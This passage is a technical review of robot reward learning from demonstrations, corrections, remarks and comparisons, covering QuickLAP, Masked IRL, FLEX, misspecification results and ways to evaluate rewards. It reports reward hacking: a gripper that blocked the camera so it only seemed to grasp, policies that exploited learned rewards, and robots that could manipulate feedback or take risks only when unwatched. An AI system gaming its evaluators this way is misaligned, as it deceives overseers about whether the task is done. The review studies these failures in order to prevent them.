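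If the language model cannot interpret the remark at all, $\sigma^2$ is very large and the update reduces to the push-only update, $\Delta\Phi/\Lambda$. The update is $\mu$ when the interpretation is certain, because $\sigma^2$ is then zero. When a driver near both a cone and a puddle shouts "Stay away!", the model should mark both features and propose small changes with moderate confidence, which gives the steering more influence on the result.

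The language model's input includes what the correction did, so its proposal may already include evidence from the steering, which the update then counts again. But when Abi Nader and colleagues withheld that information, the results got worse because the model could no longer connect a vague remark to anything on the road.

### How much the remarks help

The researchers measured the error in the learned weights after rescaling both the learned and the true weights to the same overall size. They compared QuickLAP with the push-only update, a version that uses the mask but not the proposed changes, and a "language only" version that uses the proposed changes but leaves the correction out of the update. (The language model still sees the correction in that version.)

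| Error in the weights | Correction only | Correction and mask | Language only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Simulated car, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | – | 0.076 |
| 15 people correcting a simulated car | 0.58 | – | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Abi Nader and colleagues say that QuickLAP reduces error by over 70% compared with correction-only and simpler combined methods. The reductions are 87% for the cone and 75% for the puddle, but about 56% on the simulated arm and 21% with the 15 people.

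The simulated remarks were easier to interpret than real ones. They ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone", but all were requests to avoid an obstacle that the robot had a feature for. The language-only version therefore did as well as full QuickLAP in the arm simulation. It also did about as well in a pilot study in which 12 expert users corrected a Franka arm with a 3D mouse while talking.

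The 15 people in the driving study were not experts in the system, though many had a technical background. They first watched the driving they were supposed to teach, then corrected the car with a steering wheel and a microphone. Some said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't match any of the robot's features. Language alone was no better than steering alone, and only the combination reduced the error. This result is better evidence for combining the two than the larger gains in simulation.

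People also ranked QuickLAP above both alternatives and found it more understandable than the correction-only version (3.83 against 2.03 on a seven-point scale). They didn't find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. Abi Nader and colleagues also report that people found it significantly more collaborative, but this is doubtful. Their preprint gives a p-value of 0.048 for the overall difference in collaboration ratings, but the reported test statistic (F = 2.714, with 2 and 28 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.08.

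QuickLAP is also slower than the push-only update. Recording the remark took about a second, transcribing it took one or two more, and each call to the language model took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels roughly 40 to 80 metres in that time. The driver still has to steer around the cone ahead, and the remark can only improve how the car handles later ones.

### Masked IRL: telling the reward what to ignore

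QuickLAP adjusts the weights of features that a designer has already listed. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a neural network that computes a reward from an instruction and the raw state. One network can serve people with different wishes, because each person types their own instruction.

In this task, which resembles the coffee desk example, a Franka arm carries a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each moment, 12 for the position and orientation of the gripper and 7 for the positions of everything else. With only a few demonstrations, the network can easily learn to rely on the wrong numbers. If the person happened to stand on the left in every demonstration of "stay away from the laptop", the network might learn to reward paths according to where the person stands.

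To prevent this, a language model marks which of the 19 numbers matter for each instruction. Training then penalizes the network for reacting to the others:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ matters and 0 otherwise, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to number $j$. Suppose the instruction concerns only the laptop, but adding noise to the person's position changes the reward by 0.2. That adds 0.2 to the penalty, and training reduces the penalty by making the reward less sensitive to where the person is. The full loss is the usual maximum-entropy loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty.

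A simpler option is to replace the irrelevant numbers with zeros. This worked well when the researchers supplied perfect masks, but poorly with masks from the language model. If the model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network never receives it. With the penalty, the network can still use the position if the demonstrations support doing so strongly enough.

In simulation, people could like, dislike or ignore being close to the table, the laptop, the person or the person's face, and they could have similar preferences about the mug's orientation, which gives 242 combinations. The network was trained on 40 of them and then briefly on 30 new ones, and was scored by how often it preferred the better of two paths. Masked IRL beat a network that received the instruction without masking by up to 15%, and needed up to 4.7 times less data to reach similar performance.

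For the test on a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences by guiding the arm by hand. Each network then chose the best of a set of recorded paths, and the researchers measured how far its choice fell short of the true best. The average shortfall was 44.8% smaller with masks from the language model than without masking, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks, so the language model's mistakes removed a noticeable part of the benefit. The networks chose among existing paths, so this tests the reward but not how well the arm would plan and carry out a new movement.

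### Finding the missing word

The paper also deals with instructions that leave something out, such as "Stay close" or just "Table". The language model receives the demonstration and the shortest path between its endpoints, and rewrites the instruction to explain the difference. This builds on *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which compared demonstrations with what the robot would normally do.

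Suppose the shortest path runs over the laptop, but the demonstration curves away from it and towards the person. The instruction "stay away" would then probably refer to the laptop, and "stay close" to the person. When several objects fit, the model returns several instructions, and each becomes a training example.

The rewritten instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. They also led to better masks:

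| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that mattered | Share of numbers that mattered that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Rewritten | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

When an instruction is vague, the model mostly errs by marking too much as relevant. Rewriting the instruction reduces that error considerably but makes the model slightly more likely to miss something that matters.

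On new preferences, Masked IRL with rewritten instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than the unmasked network with vague ones. This comparison slightly favours Masked IRL because the researchers ran the rewriting step five times and trained on the most accurate run, which a robot in someone's home couldn't identify. They also tested preferences about only one object at a time. If a person prefers the shortest path, the language model has no difference to explain.

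### FLEX: editing the list of features

Neither method helps when a person cares about something the robot doesn't represent, such as the mug's height in the earlier example. FLEX (*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, 2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, lets people change the list of features by talking. It uses language to choose which features the reward contains and demonstrations to set how much each one counts.

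After each remark, a language model can make three kinds of edits. Suppose someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to a robot that currently keeps track of a wooden bowl.

1. ADD checks whether the existing features can explain the remark. If they can't, the model names a new one, here distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
2. GENERALIZE works out the purpose behind the remark and broadens features to match. Distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronics, which also covers a phone.
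3. MASK checks each feature in turn and removes those that no longer matter, here the bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. ADD comes first so that the other two steps can also process the new feature, and MASK comes last so that it evaluates features in their final form.

The researchers first tested FLEX on small grids, using remarks such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." They compared it with three alternatives: the method of Peng and colleagues, which only adds features; a method that starts from an exhaustive list and only removes features; and a single request to the language model for a new list. Scores run from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best.

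| Edits needed | Only adds | Only removes | Single request | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers conclude that all three edits are necessary. This result is partly due to the test's design, since they made each scenario require particular edits. The poor results of the single request are more informative, because that method could make any edit and often made the wrong one.

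A second test gave a simulated Franka arm five remarks in sequence, with new objects added to the scene between remarks. The arm carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, or a bowling ball past fragile objects. FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two remarks and kept it. The other methods got worse as remarks accumulated, because they collected irrelevant features or fitted the latest scene too closely.

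Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. Compared with the remove-only method, only the difference in understanding was significant. The researchers also combined these people's remarks with demonstrations that experts recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of the series. Nobody has yet tested the complete loop with a person correcting a real arm.

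Generalizing has a side effect that the tests don't cover. The example code in FLEX's prompt averages a feature over all the objects it applies to. Suppose the arm is penalized for coming within 40 centimetres of electronics. When the mug passes 10 centimetres from the laptop, the feature is 0.3. If someone leaves a phone at the far end of the desk, the average falls to 0.15, although the mug is just as close to the laptop. With the same weight, the direct path might now score better than the detour. Adding up the penalties, or using the largest one, would avoid this.

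### When the language model misjudges what matters

A language model's guess about what someone cares about can be wrong, and the consequences differ between these methods.

In QuickLAP, a wrong mask can make a correction with a remark less effective than a silent one. Suppose a driver steers away from a puddle and says "Watch out!", but the language model marks only a nearby cone as relevant. If the steering changes the distance from the puddle by 0.4, the same correction made silently would change the puddle's weight by 0.4. With the remark, and the variance and precision used earlier for an irrelevant feature, the weight changes by only 0.004, so the driver would need about 100 such corrections to match the silent one.

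If the language model is too confident, the update follows its proposal and the steering has no effect. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the model's confidence reflects how often it is right, and acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when it doesn't.

Masked IRL tolerates errors in the mask better, because its penalty reduces the network's use of a masked-out number without preventing it. The protection depends on $\lambda$ and on how many demonstrations contradict the mask.

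The demonstrations can correct for a feature that FLEX wrongly adds by giving it a weight near zero, but they cannot restore one that MASK wrongly removes. The person then has to notice the problem and make another remark so that ADD can restore the feature.

In 105 separate trials of each step, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one remark in six would produce at least one wrong edit, and the chance of at least one wrong edit in a series of five remarks would be 61%. FLEX's high scores suggest that many of these errors do little harm or that later steps repair them.

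The language model is also most likely to be wrong about people with unusual wishes, because it relies on common sense. Someone might want to protect a new laptop but not care about the broken phone next to it. If FLEX combines both into "electronics", the reward has one weight for both, and the arm will detour around the phone until the person says something.

A robot could also check its guess with the person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot looks at how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If people always keep the mug the same distance from the laptop but vary its height, they may not care about height, or they may not have thought to demonstrate it. The robot tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a study with a real Franka arm, this recovered people's rewards better than asking random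 questions did.

### When words and behaviour conflict

One driver in the QuickLAP study told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it. Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP avoided the error that learning from the steering alone would have caused.

With the earlier numbers for the cone, but with the steering reducing the distance by 0.4, the weight changes by

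$$\frac{0.25 \times (-0.4) + 1.0}{1 \times 0.25 + 1} = 0.72$$

The car still learns to avoid cones, only slightly less than the 0.88 it would have learned from steering in the right direction. The steering alone would have changed the weight by −0.4. If the language model's interpretation of the remark had been much less certain, with a variance of 10, the change would have been −0.27.

In this example, the update favours the words over the steering as long as the variance is below 2.5. In the simplest version of the formula that Abi Nader and colleagues suggest for turning confidence into variance, this corresponds to any confidence above about 0.29. Favouring the words was right for a driver whose hands slipped, but the update would favour them just as strongly if the driver had steered correctly and misspoken.

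The update also doesn't detect the conflict. The variance of the new estimate is $1/(\Lambda + 1/\sigma^2)$, or 0.2 here, whether or not the words and the steering agree, so the estimate of 0.72 has the same variance as an estimate of 0.88 would have had. A designer could add a check that compares the directions of the proposed change and the correction, and have the car ask the driver when they differ. Abi Nader and colleagues say they have yet to measure how well QuickLAP handles contradictions in general.

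When an instruction and behaviour conflict, FLEX would follow the behaviour. If someone says "stay away from the laptop" but their demonstrations pass close to it, the remark adds a feature for the laptop, and the demonstrations give that feature a weight that permits or even rewards being close. In Masked IRL, the mask likewise lets the reward depend on the laptop without setting whether being close raises or lowers it. The network would learn that from everyone's demonstrations of similar instructions, so a single contradictory demonstration might make little difference. Neither paper tested such a conflict.

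FLEX never uses words to change a weight, so it can't make full use of some remarks, even when they are consistent. If the robot already has a feature for the laptop, "Stay even further away from the laptop" gives it no new feature to add, and the person would have to demonstrate a wider detour. QuickLAP could raise the laptop feature's weight straight away, although the language model would have to guess how much further the person meant.

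## Why a learned reward departs from what people want, and how to detect it

A learned reward can differ from what people want for five reasons. The first is that the feedback may contain too little information. Hwang and colleagues point out that if someone guides a robot's arm around a laptop and towards the person sitting next to it, the robot could infer that it should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or just move in curves. The reward may also depend on misleading features, the robot's model of how people behave may be wrong, training may produce behaviour that exploits errors in the reward, and the robot's behaviour may change the feedback.

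### Rewards that fit the same data

More demonstrations would rule out some of these explanations, but not all. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which differences between reward functions would remain even with unlimited data from a person who behaved exactly as the robot assumed. Some of these differences never matter, while others matter only when the setting changes.

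| How the learned reward differs from the true one | Same setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward is twice as large | Harmless | Harmless |
| It includes potential-based shaping | Harmless | Harmless if the discount factor stays the same |
| It divides reward differently among the possible outcomes of an action | Harmless if the average is the same | Can change the best action if the outcomes become more or less likely |
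| It gives arbitrary rewards to situations the robot can't reach | Harmless | Can change the best action if the robot can now reach them |

The third difference arises when a robot learns the average value of an action instead of the value of each outcome. Suppose a robot that carries a mug quickly spills the coffee 10% of the time. Its owner values a dry delivery at 10 and a spill at −10, so a quick trip is worth 8 on average. A careful trip never spills but takes longer, and is worth 5. From the owner's demonstrations, the robot might learn that a quick trip is worth 8 whether or not the coffee spills. Both reward functions favour the quick trip by the same margin, so no number of demonstrations at this spill rate could distinguish them. If the owner then fills the mug to the brim and the risk of a spill rises to 50%, a quick trip is worth 0 on average to the owner, but the learned reward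 is still 8.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new setting, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any average value at all. The proof requires a reward that depends on what happens after the action. It doesn't apply to a reward that depends only on the situation and the action, because that reward is the same for every outcome.

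A comparison between a clip with a spill and one without would resolve the question about the mug. In theory, noisy comparisons of clips of any length reveal every reward except those for events that can't happen. Comparisons by someone who never makes mistakes reveal less, because that person always picks the better clip, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. A noisily rational person makes more mistakes when the difference is 1 point, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how large the difference is. To use this, the robot would have to ask the same question many times and know exactly how the person's mistakes arise, which is unrealistic in practice.

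Combining types of feedback helps when each type leaves different aspects of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues found that most types leave similar aspects undetermined within one setting, and they suggest collecting data in several settings. The robot in the example would learn more from watching its owner carry a full mug once than from watching another hundred trips with a half-full one.

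Until it has such data, the robot can keep several candidate rewards and check whether they all lead to the same next action. With the full mug, one candidate scores the quick trip higher and the other scores the careful trip higher, so the robot should ask about spills before it moves. Inverse reward design uses the same uncertainty to plan for the worst case among the candidates. Asking and worst-case planning both fail if every candidate leaves out the same thing people care about. For example, a designer might train five reward networks on the same demonstrations and find that none of them penalises spills. The robot would then have no reason to ask about spills or plan to avoid them.

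### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

A robot can also learn to reward the wrong property because it usually occurs together with the right one, an error called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied this in simulated tasks where a robot arm had to touch a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch. A program with access to the true reward compared pairs of recorded attempts, so the 52,326 training comparisons for each task contained no human error. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on that reward.

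| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one (277 versus 124 in the feeding task). The reinforcement learning algorithm had therefore worked correctly, and the error was in the reward.

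Most of the feeding recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon towards the back of the head was therefore nearly always an improvement, so the network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and it gives a higher reward to a spoon behind the person's head than to one in their mouth.

The arm that was supposed to touch a target learned to fold up and spin. Fast joint movement was slightly more common in the good parts of the recordings, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This weight hurt the network's predictions little because the recorded speeds were moderate. But a policy can make the arm spin so fast that even a small weight produces a large reward.

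A policy can make a similar mistake even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A policy rewarded for getting the coin may learn to run to the right instead. Training on levels with the coin in other places might fix this, but better feedback about the coin wouldn't.

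Tien and colleagues removed measurements irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. This greatly improved the arm that had to touch a target, but not the feeding arm. The feeding arm was misled by the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which could not be removed because the reward has to include it. The masks that Hwang and colleagues get from a language model probably have the same limit, since a mask can specify that the spoon's position matters but not how it matters.

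Missing measurements caused worse failures. In a separate feeding test, the reward model had no information about where the food went. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant measurements. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food information, so the failures occurred because the reward model couldn't evaluate the feeding without it.

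The problem didn't arise for a simulated runner, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. In that case, the reward learned from the largest dataset scored the better policy higher. A program, not people, made all these comparisons. If anything, that makes the high accuracy figures more worrying, because human mistakes would add to the problem. When simulated mistakes were added, accuracy on new comparisons stayed high while the policies got much worse.

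### Finding and teaching a missing feature

A person's feedback may look irrational if the robot lacks a feature they care about. In their 2020 paper on misspecified hypothesis spaces, Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate $\beta$ along with the reward weights. The estimate is low when no set of weights makes a push or demonstration look sensible.

The noisily rational choice model shows why. The slope of the log probability of a choice $c$ with respect to $\beta$ is

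$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = r(c) - \sum_{c'} P(c' \mid r, \mathcal{C})\, r(c')$$

The best estimate of $\beta$ is therefore the value at which the model's predicted average reward equals the reward of the actual choice. Suppose four possible pushes have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 under one candidate set of weights. If the person chose the push worth 2, the best estimate of $\beta$ is 0.42. If they chose the push worth 1, which is below the average of 1.5, the best estimate is zero. An estimate close to zero for every candidate set of weights suggests that the robot lacks a feature.

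A low $\beta$ could also mean that the person is clumsy or distracted, and one push isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A series of pushes is more informative, because someone who keeps pushing the mug down towards the table is probably doing it on purpose. The test can also miss a real gap if each downward push happens to move the mug away from the laptop too, because concern for the laptop then explains the pushes well enough. It also wouldn't have caught the errors in Tien and colleagues' three main tasks, where the learned rewards explained over 90% of the choices.

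Once the robot suspects a gap, the person can teach it the missing feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* has them guide the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from high above the table down to its surface. The robot assumes that the feature decreases all the way. It then trains a neural network $\phi$ on pairs of positions from this movement, with the same formula that it would use for a person's comparisons:

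$$P(\text{earlier position has more of the feature}) = \sigma\big(\phi(s_{\text{earlier}}) - \phi(s_{\text{later}})\big)$$

A movement with 20 recorded positions yields 190 such pairs, so a few movements can provide a lot of training data. The robot adds the new feature to its list and goes back to learning weights from the person's feedback.

The itch-scratching results support teaching features separately. More comparisons, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant measurements did not produce a robot that could scratch, but performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a feature indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement. However, a person can teach a feature separately only if they know what is missing and can show it by moving the arm. A proper scratch is harder to show than height because it depends on force and on where the arm last touched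 the skin.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Even with the right features, the robot needs a model of how people's wishes affect what they do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in this model can cause a large error in the learned reward when actions vary continuously, like the force of a push. For any set of demonstrations, there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong.

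The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In one example, the robot sees a single action, a number between 0 and 1. Only if the imaginary person has one particular kind of reward are they a billion times more likely than the robot assumes to choose a number in a tiny interval around that action. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

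They also proved a more hopeful result, which requires people to respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. The average squared error in the inferred weights $\hat{w}$ then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{w} - w^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $w^*$ is the person's true weights. $D$ measures how much the person's behaviour differs from the robot's model of it, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the weights. Under this condition, better models of people give a tighter bound on the error.

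The limit can be too loose to help in a particular case. Hong and colleagues derive an upper bound on $D$ for people who care less about the future than the robot assumes. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 for the person and 0.99 for the robot's model, the bound is 640. For comparison, $D$ is only 1.4 between a person who always takes the same action and a model that picks among four at random.

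Their experiments are more encouraging than that figure. Ten people played a spacecraft-landing game, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then had another program infer the imitation's goal from its behavior. The program's estimate of the goal steadily improved as its model of the player moved from a nearly perfect player towards the imitation. The only unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad, so the test was much easier than learning what someone wants from a household robot.

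Skalse and Abate (2022) used a stricter standard in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked which wrong assumptions about people's behaviour would still lead a robot with unlimited demonstrations to a reward with exactly the same best policies as the true reward. If the robot assumes people always act perfectly, it meets this standard only when that assumption is exactly right. Assuming noisily rational choices leaves room for many errors, as long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. For example, the robot can have the wrong $\beta$ and still learn the right behaviour.

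The harm from a wrong $\beta$ depends on the amount and variety of data. With unlimited demonstrations, a wrong $\beta$ only makes all the rewards too large or too small. With a few pieces of feedback, it makes the robot read too much into a mistake, and with several types of feedback, it gives some of them the wrong influence. This is why a wrong $\beta$ did harm in PIE and in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues.

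Under any of the standard models of how people choose, a robot can learn the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what actions do. Suppose a person can get something worth 4 now or something worth 10 two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later option is worth only 2.5 to them now, so they take the 4. A robot that assumes perfect choices and a discount factor of 0.95 concludes that the later option is worth at most 4.4 when it arrives. It would then wrongly choose something worth 6 over that option, even if both came after the same delay.

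Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a nearly correct discount factor will presumably give nearly correct behaviour, but their yes-or-no standard can't show this. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead requires the learned reward to be within a chosen distance of the true one.

The obvious fix is to model people's biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared reward inference that assumed the correct type of bias with inference that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a simulated person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A robot that models this draws no conclusion about the distant reward, while a robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that it can't be much better than the nearby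 one. But modelling a bias requires knowing which one a person has, and behaviour alone may not reveal whether they dislike the distant option or never considered it.

### Options the person never had

The robot may also be wrong about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

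The researchers simulated people who demonstrated paths across grids with lava. They varied the set of paths the person could choose from and the set the robot believed was available. Then they measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. Each average below covers 24 cases.

| Best path available to | How the sets differ | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot's model | Robot's set is missing some of the person's paths | 0.04 |
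| Person and robot's model | Robot's set has extra paths | −0.04 |
| Person and robot's model | Each set has paths the other lacks | −0.001 |
| Robot's model only | Robot's set has extra paths | 0.23 |
| Robot's model only | Each set has paths the other lacks | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the typical case was harmless. The high average in the last row comes from rare but severe failures, and one case, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of it. In such cases the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a person has only two paths, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. If the robot assumes the person's other options were all shorter and had less lava, the person seems to have picked the worst path. The robot then infers that they like lava and long paths.

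Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set of options. This makes the error in the last row less likely, but it can cause the one in the row above, where the robot believes that people rejected something they never had. The peanut shopper is an example of this error, since the robot's set was already larger than the shopper's.

A robot can easily detect that it has assumed the wrong set of options when a person does something outside that set. It can then fall back on cautious behaviour. When the choice is in the set but seems strange, the robot could ask whether the person knew about the alternatives. If someone is choosing peanuts, asking "Did you see the other packet?" is a small interruption compared with learning the wrong preference.

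### What training does to small errors

A reward with small errors may work well until a robot tries to maximise it. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, but the learned reward for each is off by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the robot tries ten of them and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. If it tries all 1,000, the highest score will be about 3.2 points too high on average, even though the chosen behaviour is no better than the rest.

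In 2017, OpenAI described a case from Christiano and colleagues' work on human preferences. People judged videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera would have rewarded the same trick. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

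Recent cases involve automated judges. In 2026 experiments by Liang and colleagues, for example, a real arm trained with the RoboReward model learned to pick up the wrong object. The arm still became more successful overall, so exploiting a reward's errors doesn't always ruin a policy. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues is a less clear case. Their simulated arm did worse when they gave brain signals the largest weight, but it may not have exploited any particular error.

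Policy training also takes the robot into situations unlike those in the reward model's training data. Tien and colleagues measured this by training a classifier to tell that data from the final policy's behaviour, then using its output to estimate the divergence between the two. The divergence is larger when they are easier to tell apart. For the feeding robot, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward model had all the relevant measurements and 45.7 when it had no information about the food.

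Collecting fresh feedback on what the new policy does doesn't always fix this. Tien and colleagues tried it for 50 rounds. In each round, a program sampled ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the older recordings, and updated the reward and the policy. The reward's predictions remained accurate, but the policy still performed badly. The researchers call this test preliminary, and Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot did learn its backflips in a similar loop.

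The other common remedy is to limit how far the policy may move from familiar behaviour. Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the learned reward:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \hat{r} - \lambda\, d$$

Here $d$ is the classifier's estimate of how unfamiliar the behaviour is, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10, and none helped. The policy apparently found behaviour that the classifier also misjudged, which made the results worse. They didn't update the classifier during training, so this result covers only penalties that use a fixed classifier. A designer can impose a stricter limit by using the reward only to sort recordings for imitation, as Wu and colleagues did with their video models, but the robot then can't discover anything better than the recordings contain.

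### When the robot can change the feedback

All of these errors could occur even if the person's feedback were honest and independent of the robot. In practice, a robot that learns from smiles can also do things that make people smile. In an invented example, an arm can play a cheerful tune as it carries the mug, and its owner is equally likely to like or dislike the route.

| | No tune | Tune |
|---|---|---|
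| Chance of a smile if the owner likes the route | 60% | 85% |
| Chance of a smile if the owner dislikes it | 20% | 80% |
| Average chance of a smile | 40% | 82.5% |
| Chance that the owner likes the route, given a smile | 75% | 52% |

Suppose a robot uses people's smiles to learn which route they prefer, and playing a tune doubles the number of smiles. If the robot treats each smile as reward, it will learn to play the tune, even though this doesn't improve the route. It has no such incentive if it treats smiles as evidence about the route, because a smile after the tune reveals almost nothing about whether the route was good.

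This follows from Bayes' rule. Averaged over the signals $c$ that the robot expects, its belief after the signal must equal its belief before:

$$\sum_c P(c)\,P(r \mid c) = P(r)$$

In the example without the tune, the robot has a 40% chance of ending up 75% sure that the owner likes the route, and a 60% chance of ending up 33% sure. Weighted by those chances, the average is 50%, which is where the robot started. The robot can't expect to move its belief in a chosen direction by choosing which signals to provoke.

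The guarantee depends on a correct model of how the robot's behaviour affects the signal. If the robot plays the tune but interprets smiles as if it hadn't, its belief that the owner likes the route will rise from 50% to 68% on average, for no good reason. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has a similar strength and weakness. The robot's reward depends on what the person wants, so a smile has no value in itself, but the model assumes that those wishes stay fixed. If owners gradually get used to mugs passing over their laptops, the model doesn't settle whether the arm should serve their original wishes or the ones it helped to create.

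These are mathematical results, and there is much less evidence from robots. The gripper that blocked the camera is the clearest observed case, although it changed what people saw rather than how they felt. Li and colleagues could hardly have observed the problem, and neither could Kim and colleagues, because both groups trained their learners on recorded reactions, which the learners couldn't change. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that such robots are safe.

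Takeovers create a similar incentive. RLIF penalises a robot whenever a person steps in, so a robot could avoid penalties by driving well or by taking risks only when nobody is watching. A designer can reduce this incentive by having someone review recordings from unsupervised periods. For robots that learn from facial expressions, the designer could have other people judge the task from separate video that doesn't show the robot's attempts to entertain. These checks require some of the effort that implicit feedback was supposed to save, and the reviewers can still be wrong about what the owner wanted.

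### Testing a reward before using it

The quickest test of a learned reward is how well it predicts feedback it wasn't trained on. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, more accurate rewards trained better policies, but Tien and colleagues found that a reward with 99.5% accuracy could train a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

The two studies differ in ways that may explain this. Lee and colleagues compared rewards that ranged from poor to good, whereas Tien and colleagues' rewards were all highly accurate, so the remaining differences in accuracy mattered less than how the rewards behaved outside the data. Lee and colleagues also used the reward to refine a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. Tien and colleagues trained their policies from scratch, so the policies could more easily drift into unfamiliar behaviour. Held-out accuracy can reveal a bad reward but can't show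 that a reward is safe to maximise, and it is probably more useful when the policy will stay close to the recordings.

A second approach compares the learned reward directly with the true one. EPIC, a measure that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first removes differences due to potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations and actions, and turns it into a distance:

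$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. Scaling a reward up or down doesn't change the distance. But the distance depends on which situations the designer chooses, as Tien and colleagues found when they used both their training data and the situations the policy encountered.

| Learned reward | Distance on the training data | Distance on the policy's behaviour |
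|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Trained on error-free choices | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Trained on noisy choices | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network and the noisy choices appear to give better rewards when measured on the training data, but both rankings reverse when measured on the policy's behaviour, where the larger network's reward is unrelated to the true one. A designer can't know which states the policy will visit until after training it. EPIC also requires the true reward, which nobody has for a real owner, so it is mainly useful for testing learning methods in simulation.

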